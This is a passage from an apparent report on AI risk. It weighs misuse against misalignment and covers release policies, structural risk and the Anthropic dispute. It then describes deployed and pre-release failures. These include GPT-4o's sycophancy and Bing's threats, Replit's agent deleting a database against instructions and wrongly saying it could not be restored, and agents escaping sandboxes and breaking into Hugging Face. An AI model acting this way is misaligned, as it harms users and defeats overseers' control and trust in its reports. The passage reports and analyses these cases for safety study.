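How many malicious people can use a model, and how much they can do with it, depends on how the developer releases it.

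| Form of release | Who can use the model | Ways round the limits | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Staff and approved customers | Stolen credentials, or an approved user who means harm | Vet users, watch them and withdraw access |
| Public access | Anyone with an account | False identities, resellers, stolen keys, or requests split into innocent-looking parts | Refuse requests, watch for abuse and ban accounts |
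| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Further training that removes the safeguards | Almost nothing about copies already downloaded |

Restricting access has the best record of preventing misuse so far. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models, which it keeps from the general public. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. This is encouraging, though a model with few, vetted users would show little misuse even if its own safeguards were poor.

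Restrictions on public access have had mixed results. In one biology case, filters on the stronger Claude models left a researcher with only the weakest ones, which mainly provided clerical help. In another, the operator of a service for life scientists regained access within days of a ban. The service later used other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. The lone political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys. Banning an account makes misuse slower and more expensive, but a determined operator can often come back.

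Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider open-weight release the most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse, because users can reverse the safety training. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. The surveillance system in Mali also ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant who built it.

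Open release also has advantages. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that it helps independent safety researchers, and that if only a few actors control powerful AI, they might misuse it.

The three forms of release also do not stay separate. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to an unauthorised distillation campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation can pass on dangerous abilities without the original model's safeguards, so a developer's careful release policy may protect people only until someone else has copied the model.

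### Aligned to whom?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a trade-off between misalignment and misuse that depends on the alignment target, their term for the group whose goals a system serves. A system that serves only this group has no goals that protect anyone else. In theory, the trade-off would disappear if the group included everyone whose interests matter morally. But users can talk a model out of its restrictions, and anyone able to retrain it can give it a new target.

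Alignment methods also make a model more useful to people who would misuse it. Training from human feedback usually aims to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful and honest model gives better instructions for any project, including a plan to kill people, and only the training for harmlessness counters this. Some safety researchers also want systems to accept correction from people, but a system that accepts any correction will accept a malicious one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry that alignment will partly succeed, producing systems that are controllable enough to carry out long plans but not robust enough to refuse harmful ones.

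They accept that this outcome is avoidable. A very capable system with a firm goal of resisting misuse might well succeed, and research on keeping a model's behaviour stable under attack could reduce misuse without making the model more obedient. They examine only a few techniques and call the matter speculative. Their conclusion also depends on whose wishes the system follows. A model aligned with a responsible developer's intentions will refuse the hacker, so the conflict is greatest for systems that do whatever the current user wants.

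Developers could also misuse AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that the people who build a powerful system could use it to dominate everyone else, or a dictator could force them to hand over control. The *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, describes war as perhaps the most worrying route to a misuse catastrophe and also discusses permanent totalitarian rule. (Its definition of misuse is broader than the one used here, because it includes reckless deployment as well as deliberate harm.) Governments and large companies are few, but they already have money, staff and laboratories, and a one-in-a-million estimate for ordinary users does not cover them.

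### Does it matter who directs the power?

Nielsen thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, "whether that power is then wielded by humans or by out-of-control machines", and that the debate about misuse and rogue AI misplaces the emphasis. Deep knowledge of nature can be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to modern medicine and electronics, and also to nuclear weapons. A system that greatly speeds up science might discover what he calls a recipe for ruin, a cheap and easy technology capable of ending humanity. Once it exists, a cult, an army or a misaligned system could use it.

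Nielsen thinks that alignment work reduces some risks but also brings dangerous capabilities closer. Training from human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and its success helped start a race towards superintelligence. Aligning one company's system does not help much if armies or criminals can build another without the restrictions. He doesn't deny that AI could escape control, and he rejects the reading that he is worried about misuse rather than loss of control.

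Nielsen's case depends on whether a recipe for ruin exists and how well societies can defend themselves. He says that nobody knows of such a recipe yet. The best reply he considers is that people will control laboratory equipment, screen orders for genetic material, and use the police and intelligence services, with AI to help them. Societies have dealt with thousands of innovations in roughly this way, by solving problems as they arose. He expects this approach to work for a while and then fail, because superintelligence may advance faster than institutions can adapt. Past success with slower technologies doesn't show whether institutions can keep up with superintelligence.

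Even if Nielsen is right about the source of the danger, it still matters who directs the power, because different measures stop different actors.

### Stopping a person and stopping a system

Defenders of the no-malicious-actor argument can accept that every large service has malicious users and still hold that society is better prepared for them than for misaligned AI. Someone who wants to misuse a model has to ask it for help, which gives the company a chance to refuse. ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Investigators can trace accounts and tell the authorities. Even when a model helps, a supplier may refuse to sell the materials, an accomplice may talk, and fear of prison may deter the person.

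Many of these measures would miss a misaligned system. A filter on requests would not catch the problem if the user's request is innocent, and banning the user would not remove the source of the harm. The model's refusals come from the same training that left it with an unintended aim, so they may fail when it pursues that aim. Criminal penalties would not deter it. Monitoring the model's actions and limiting its permissions would still help, but a capable system might learn to work around both. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that society can influence the motives, resources and surroundings that misuse depends on, but by assumption could not stop a system powerful enough to overcome humanity if it tried to do so suddenly. They add that laws and institutions would matter much more if people lost control gradually.

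The difference is smaller for today's models. A developer that discovers a misaligned tendency can withdraw or retrain every copy it hosts, but a criminal it bans may open another account the next week. The defender's answer is strongest for systems that can hide their faults or resist correction.

Premise 4 is partly right. Catastrophic misuse requires someone who wants the harm, since misuse is deliberate by definition. But malicious people with access to capable models are not rare once a service has hundreds of millions of users. People who want a catastrophe and could cause one with current models still seem rare. Their rarity depends on safeguards and on the difficulty of acting in the physical world, and it may change as models improve and spread.

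The contrast between misuse, which needs a malicious actor, and misalignment, which does not, holds best for small internal deployments. If ten ordinary employees use a model that nobody else can reach, and one person in a million wants mass harm, the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 1 in 100,000. Vetting the employees could lower that chance further, but it would not affect any unintended aim the model has.

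## Are malice and good intentions the only two cases?

The company in the coding example wanted good code and got a security hole. Suppose nobody checked whether the system was writing tests that were too easy, although any competent team would have. Or suppose an engineer did check and warned the managers, who released the system anyway because a rival was about to launch. Nobody wants the hole in either case, but it would be too generous to call those managers well-intentioned.

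The law has names for two kinds of fault that do not require malice. Negligence is failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take. Recklessness is knowingly taking a risk that the circumstances do not justify.

The no-malicious-actor argument does not depend on developers being careful. If a careful company can build a misaligned system, a careless one can do so more easily. But premise 3 covers every deployment, so the argument holds only if careful companies face some risk too. If models went wrong only when somebody cut corners, the argument would apply only to careless companies. It is not always easy to tell carelessness from an honest surprise. Anthropic's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat at a time when its models were starting to act on their own, and that mismatch could have been either a surprise or something the company should have foreseen.

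### Structural risk

In 2019 most writers on AI risk sorted harms into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. People worried about misuse therefore try to change a malicious person's motives or access, while people worried about accidents try to make engineers more careful or competent.

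Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look at structure too, meaning the incentives and competitive pressures around decision-makers. They argued that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if one person behaved differently. They compared this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

Their main example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors', and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. None of the engineers wanted anyone to die.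 Better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

Structural risk also includes harm from AI that works as its developers intended. For example, AI might help a state track another country's nuclear submarines. The other country, fearing that it could lose its ability to retaliate, might strike early in a crisis even if its aims were purely defensive. This case involves neither misalignment nor misuse, so the no-malicious-actor argument covers only part of the harm that AI could do without anyone wanting it.

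Competitive pressure can raise the risk of each deployment because it gives people who mean no harm a reason to skip a check or release a system early. It also makes their good intentions less reassuring, since a developer who would like to slow down may feel unable to.

### Does "accident" excuse negligence?

The AI researcher David Krueger also thinks that most of the existential risk from AI is structural, but he is more concerned with blame. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and negligently unless regulation stops them. When something then goes wrong, he argues, calling it an "accident" absolves people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. He also rejects "misuse", because it suggests that someone set out to destroy the world. Krueger thinks that almost nobody wants that, but that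 most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

Several readers of Krueger's post replied that calling something an accident doesn't excuse anyone. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind safety plan, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Another reader noted that the official commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. Shah thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

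One suggestion was to speak of "recklessness" or "gross negligence" instead. A reader objected that machine learning researchers would conclude that the risk was low because they did not feel reckless at work. Arguments about the developers' psychology would also distract from the properties of the AI system. This is a good reason to separate the question of whether a system is misaligned from that of who is to blame.

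Part of this dispute is only about what a word suggests, but Krueger's point also applies to the phrase "good intentions". The phrase describes what developers want and leaves out how much care they take. A company can sincerely hope that nothing goes wrong and still do very little to prevent problems.

### People who accept the harm

Some people foresee a catastrophe they don't want and contribute to it anyway. In an example from *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020), Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy and will determine whether his business thrives or struggles. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years. He probably buys one anyway, much as businesses buy petrol vehicles even when their owners expect climate change to be a catastrophe. In the end the AI systems spend all the resources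 in the universe on keeping 21st-century businesses nominally successful.

Grace asks whether this is misuse, misalignment or an accident. The AI systems' strange values prevail, which sounds like misalignment. But this happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it, which to her sounds like misuse. It may also be an accident on the part of the legislators who left the decision to him. She concludes that the outcome required both Bob and the misaligned system, and that this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

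On a stricter definition of misuse, Bob is not misusing the system, because he uses it to run his business and not to cause harm. He is therefore not a malicious actor. But he foresees the loss of control and accepts it as a side effect, so it would be odd to call it an accident from his point of view.

A company might accept such a risk without ill will towards anyone. Suppose, to use invented figures, that it expects to gain $1 billion from a deployment with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost the world $1,000 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $10 billion. But the company can lose no more than it is worth, say $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 million. If it counts only its own gains and losses, it will go ahead, and the world will be worse off on average unless the deployment brings other people at least $9 billion in benefits.

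### Is the distinction worth keeping?

Richard Ngo (2024), drawing on his earlier research at OpenAI, proposes abandoning the distinction between misuse and misalignment in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. He argues that once AI systems can act for themselves, misusing one will mostly consist of telling it to go and do something. After that, a system carrying out a terrorist's plan may look identical to one carrying out its own.

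Ngo thinks that much of the technical work is the same too. Monitoring users takes much of the same equipment as monitoring AI systems. A hidden aim that appears only in certain circumstances is similar to a back door that an attacker has planted, because in both cases some input makes the model behave completely differently. He suggests replacing the two categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AI systems trying to seize power illegitimately. Defenders usually don't need to know whether the people or the AI systems are in charge. He thinks the size of the coalition matters more, since a terrorist cell and a national army call for different policies.

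His proposal works well for a case in the DeepMind plan, where a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help copy its weights out of the company. Security staff could stop the theft without knowing whose idea it was. The helper might not be malicious, since the system could pay or deceive someone. A system deployed to a billion users would have many people to approach.

Malice and misalignment can also combine the other way round. A criminal gang might train a model to break into one company's network, and the model might then learn to spread and shut down hospitals that the gang never meant to touch. A reader of Krueger's post would count such cases as accidents, reasoning that an operator's wishes make no difference if the operator cannot get the system to fulfil them. But arresting the gang in time would have prevented the harm, so the gang's motives still matter to anyone trying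 to prevent such harm.

The best reason to keep the distinction is that misuse and misalignment often need different remedies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, relies on filters, special access for trusted users, and security against theft of the weights to guard against people who might use a model to make biological weapons. For sabotage by a model, it recommends internal monitoring and code review, along with evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive.

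The same policy partly supports Ngo. For AI that could greatly speed up research, it includes a plan to log all critical development work and search the logs for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. It recommends that developers at this stage guard against users, their own models and their own employees, including the chief executive. The distinction seems more useful for removing the cause of a problem than for noticing and stopping an attack that has already begun.

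There is also a simpler reason to keep the distinction. One of Krueger's readers reported that many people who hear of an AI catastrophe assume that somebody must have wanted it, even after repeated explanations. It is hard to correct that assumption without separate words for intended and unintended harm.

### The dispute over Anthropic

A current dispute shows how hard it can be to judge a developer's intentions. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. According to the statement, Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet "races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic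 is "not a safe AI company". By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Krueger is among the signatories.

The statement accuses Anthropic of recklessness and self-interest, condemning a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". It never suggests that Anthropic wants a catastrophe. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good" (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*).

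One of the weakened pledges concerned pausing. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy implied that the company would stop training and deploying models if it could not keep the risks acceptable. The February 2026 version dropped this. Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models as needed when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or when all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it does not yet match. It makes no such promise for a close race against a less careful rival. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

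Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's best course depends on what the others do. It argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that a single company might be unable to implement some of the planned safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

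According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe that it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund, two researchers at the governance institute GovAI, take a more mixed view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They point out that a footnote in the old pledge allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones, and they fault the company for letting people believe the pledge was binding. They also think that dropping the pledge makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely, although they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But they note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard and now promises regular public reports on risk. On balance, they prefer an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. They add that if the problem is collective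 action, Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation.

Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September, when Jacob Coxon left the company and warned that AI developers were "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reported Coxon's claim that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to the same scaling policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another co-founder had recently backed a call for international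 work on ways to slow the most advanced AI.

Both sides agree that Anthropic knows of the danger and is going ahead. They disagree about whether the circumstances justify the risk, and so about whether going ahead is reckless or a reasonable gamble. The answer depends largely on what would happen if Anthropic stopped. Its presence might lower the total risk if its rivals would otherwise carry on at the same speed with weaker safeguards. But staying in the race might raise the risk if it makes the others hurry, or if a pause would have moved governments to act. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had stopped, and any developer can defend continuing by pointing to its competitors. OpenAI is in the same position. In June 2026 both companies called for a global slowdown, and within the same fortnight both released new flagship models and filed to sell shares, as Stan (2026)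 reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*.

### A version without good intentions

The no-malicious-actor argument does not depend on how disputes of this kind are resolved. Training may leave Anthropic's models with aims that nobody at the company intended, whether its leaders are prudent, reckless or something in between. The argument is therefore stronger without the claim that developers mean well. Training can produce a misaligned system even when the developer takes reasonable care, and negligence or recklessness makes this more likely and leaves fewer safeguards to catch it. Someone may well be at fault for the resulting harm even if no one wanted it.

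## What has gone wrong in systems that were tested and released?

The best documented case is an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, more flattering to users. OpenAI tested the update, released it in April 2025, and withdrew it within days. The company published two accounts of what happened, and journalists later interviewed many of its staff.

### What OpenAI changed

The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes an attempt to make ChatGPT's default personality more intuitive and effective. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The attempt made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, the model replied that the idea had potential.

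OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the technical explanation. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, which is a component of the score used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

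An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and users' ratings for the rest, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.66. If the main signal counts for only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64.

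### Which check failed?

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it examined | Result | Why it did not stop the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | None specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed | Tests for faults such as deception mainly tracked progress and did not block launches |
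| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users given the new version | Users liked it | Users tend to like flattery |
| Expert testing | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers felt that something was slightly off | Managers gave the other results more weight |

The safety evaluations that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users, and this fault did not involve any. OpenAI had a similar gap after release. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

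The A/B test was misleading because, like the new reward signal, it depended on what users liked at the time. It therefore could not show that users were approving of bad answers. A larger trial would only have measured their approval more precisely.

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more candid one. After eight rounds of conversation, those with the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Across this and a second experiment, people rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, so a company choosing between the two models by user ratings would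 have picked the worse adviser.

Other developers' models had the problem too. Cheng and colleagues also gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

The expert testers came closest to catching the fault, but accounts of their warning differ. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times, report a more specific warning, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees told them the team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy.

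OpenAI launched anyway because trial users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". The software developer Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts. That is easier to see in hindsight, because OpenAI had no measurement to support the testers' unease, and a company that cancelled every update that made a tester uneasy would release very little.

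The lack of such a measurement is harder to excuse. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged the behaviour. The company did not intend the fault, but a more careful developer might well have caught it.

### Five days or ten months?

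OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, complaints and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its review process. It said it would treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a harmful personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the numbers looked good. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and comment directly.

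The rollback fixed only part of the problem. The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, though less obviously. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because doing so would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

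GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better at recognising mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. But some users found GPT-5 cold and missed the old model, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Dupré (2026) reported in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* that the company had announced it would retire the model by 13 February 2026. Some people could therefore use a sycophantic model for more than ten months.

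Commercial pressure continued after the rollback. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. One of the company's goals was to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### What is known about the harm

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update cannot explain all of these cases. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died two weeks before its release. His parents are suing OpenAI over GPT-4o more generally, alleging that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them.

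OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's suicide. It says that he had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that the company also blamed his "misuse" of the platform. By this it meant a breach of its terms of service, which is very different from using AI to attack other people.

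Seven more lawsuits, filed in November 2025, allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o prematurely despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, accusing it of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). At the start of December the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, 2026), and the courts have yet to decide whether the chatbot was to blame.

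*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined what chatbots had told people in such crises. The researchers collected about 390,000 messages from the conversations of 19 users who reported psychological harm, and used an AI model to label them. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in about 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Because the researchers sought out people who felt harmed and left out logs without signs of delusion, their results cannot establish how common such conversations are or whether the sycophancy caused the delusions.

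*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. In its mathematical model, even a user who updates beliefs perfectly rationally on what a chatbot reports can spiral into a false belief if the chatbot is sycophantic. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduces the problem but does not remove it, presumably because the choice of which facts to report can still mislead. This makes it plausible that sycophancy causes delusions, but the model does not show how often this happens to real people.

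After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of ChatGPT conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill even without ChatGPT. But even a small effect on a group that large could do a great deal of harm, and an A/B test that averages results across all users could easily miss it.

### Other released systems

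In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on an early version of GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. In long conversations the chatbot made threats, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft had tested it before launch, but said the trouble tended to appear in sessions of 15 or more questions. Ten days after the launch the company limited each conversation to five exchanges, which made the behaviour less likely without changing the model. It later relaxed the cap. Microsoft had wanted a search assistant, and nobody had instructed the chatbot to behave this way, so the case is a fairly clear example of unintended behaviour.

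In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. According to xAI, an update to the software around the model had brought back old instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people. The instructions were active for 16 hours before the company removed them. People had written them deliberately, apparently to make Grok blunt and engaging, but xAI said it had not intended the result.

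Two months earlier, Grok had repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. If that is right, the model was following instructions someone had given it, and the main failure was that xAI did not adequately control who could change them. This incident is therefore poor evidence that training produces unintended aims.

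Replit's coding agent did more concrete damage in July 2025. The investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application and had told it not to make further changes without permission. It deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, then told him he could not restore the data, although he was able to. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones. Little is public about how the company had tested the agent for such errors. Nobody had ordered the deletion, but one incident cannot show whether the agent had a lasting tendency to ignore instructions or made a single bad mistake.

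A case from January 2026 points mainly to misuse. People used Grok to make sexually explicit fake images, and on 9 January xAI restricted image generation to paying users. Over the next two days Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot because of sexualised images of people who had not consented. Grok produced what users asked for. Better safeguards might have stopped them, but the harm would not have happened without their requests.

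Only some well-known AI failures support the argument that misalignment needs no malicious actor. GPT-4o and Bing are the best examples, because training produced behavior the developers had not asked for. Replit's agent may be another. The two Grok failures of 2025 depended much more on instructions people had added.

### How often do released systems fail?

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, is one of the main sources on how often AI incidents happen. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, about 56% more than in 2023. The database includes deepfake scams and other deliberate abuse as well as faults in the systems themselves, so the total is not a count of misalignment.

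The increase is also hard to interpret. The database relies heavily on news reports, which favour famous products and striking stories. An offensive post on a social network is far more likely to be recorded than months of bad advice in a private conversation. As journalists become more interested in AI, they may report incidents they would once have ignored.

Wider use also raises the number of incidents, even if systems don't become less safe. ChatGPT grew from about 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to 800 million later that year. If the rate of harm per user stayed constant, that growth would produce 60% more harm. Judging whether systems are becoming more reliable requires the number of incidents per user or per conversation, and companies rarely publish enough data to calculate it.

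Lawsuits and journalists' investigations have a similar bias, because they start with people who believe AI harmed them. OpenAI's sample of conversations avoids this problem, but it measures signs of distress rather than harm done by the model, and the company chose what to look for. None of these sources gives the probability that a newly released model has a serious fault.

### How reassuring is the record?

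The GPT-4o and Bing cases support the first two premises of the argument. Their developers had ordinary commercial aims, tested their products, and still released models with tendencies they did not want. OpenAI ran more tests than most companies could afford, and the results encouraged it to go ahead with the release.

The same cases support a more optimistic view. Once a fault became public, the developer usually acted within hours or days. Lemkin recovered his data, and OpenAI replaced the April update for everyone. None of these systems tried to stop people from correcting it, the way a misaligned AI might in the catastrophic version of the argument. The alleged harms include deaths, but none comes near a catastrophe for humanity.

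How quickly a fault was corrected depended on how visible and unpopular it was. Users publicly mocked the April update, and it lasted five days. The March version was more mildly sycophantic, which pleased many users and did its harm in private, and OpenAI kept that version as the default for months. Faults that customers enjoy are likely to last longest, because the usual signs of a successful product hide them. The public record contains only faults that somebody noticed, so it cannot show what share of all faults developers catch.

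OpenAI's update exposed hundreds of millions of people to the same fault over one weekend, far faster than a malicious individual could have reached them. But because OpenAI hosted the model, it could withdraw the update from all of them within about a day of deciding to.

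## What has gone wrong before release?

The faults in GPT-4o and Bing reached people through released products. A model that can run programs and use a network can also do damage before release, because it uses these tools during training, testing and work inside the company. In reinforcement learning, it may practise fixing software on a computer the developer provides. In an evaluation, it attempts harder tasks so that the developer can measure its abilities. In internal deployment, the company's own staff use it, often to write code.

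Developers usually train and test models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to limit what a model can reach. An unreleased model still carries special risks because it may be the company's most capable model and the one its developers know least about. It may also lack the safeguards that the public version will have, and these gaps can last a long time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic left contractors' conversations unfiltered from May 2025 until April 2026.

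METR assessed agents (models that carry out a series of actions with software tools) inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they would run without permission. It also found that the agents could not have made these deployments very resistant to a determined attempt to shut them down.

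In April, Anthropic disclosed that an internal deployment of its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access. The company realised this after the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park, as Booth (2026) recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. On 20 July, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down an internal deployment that had escaped its sandbox. Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for its candour and for keeping the model offline while it built new safeguards. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while". On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious incident.

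### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain hidden text called the flag. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack so that it could choose suitable safeguards. It switched off the filters that normally block risky hacking because they would have hidden what the models could do. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can.

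Between 11 and 13 July, agents taking this test broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions that "no human directed".

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that each agent was instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it did anything else. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not published the exact wording.

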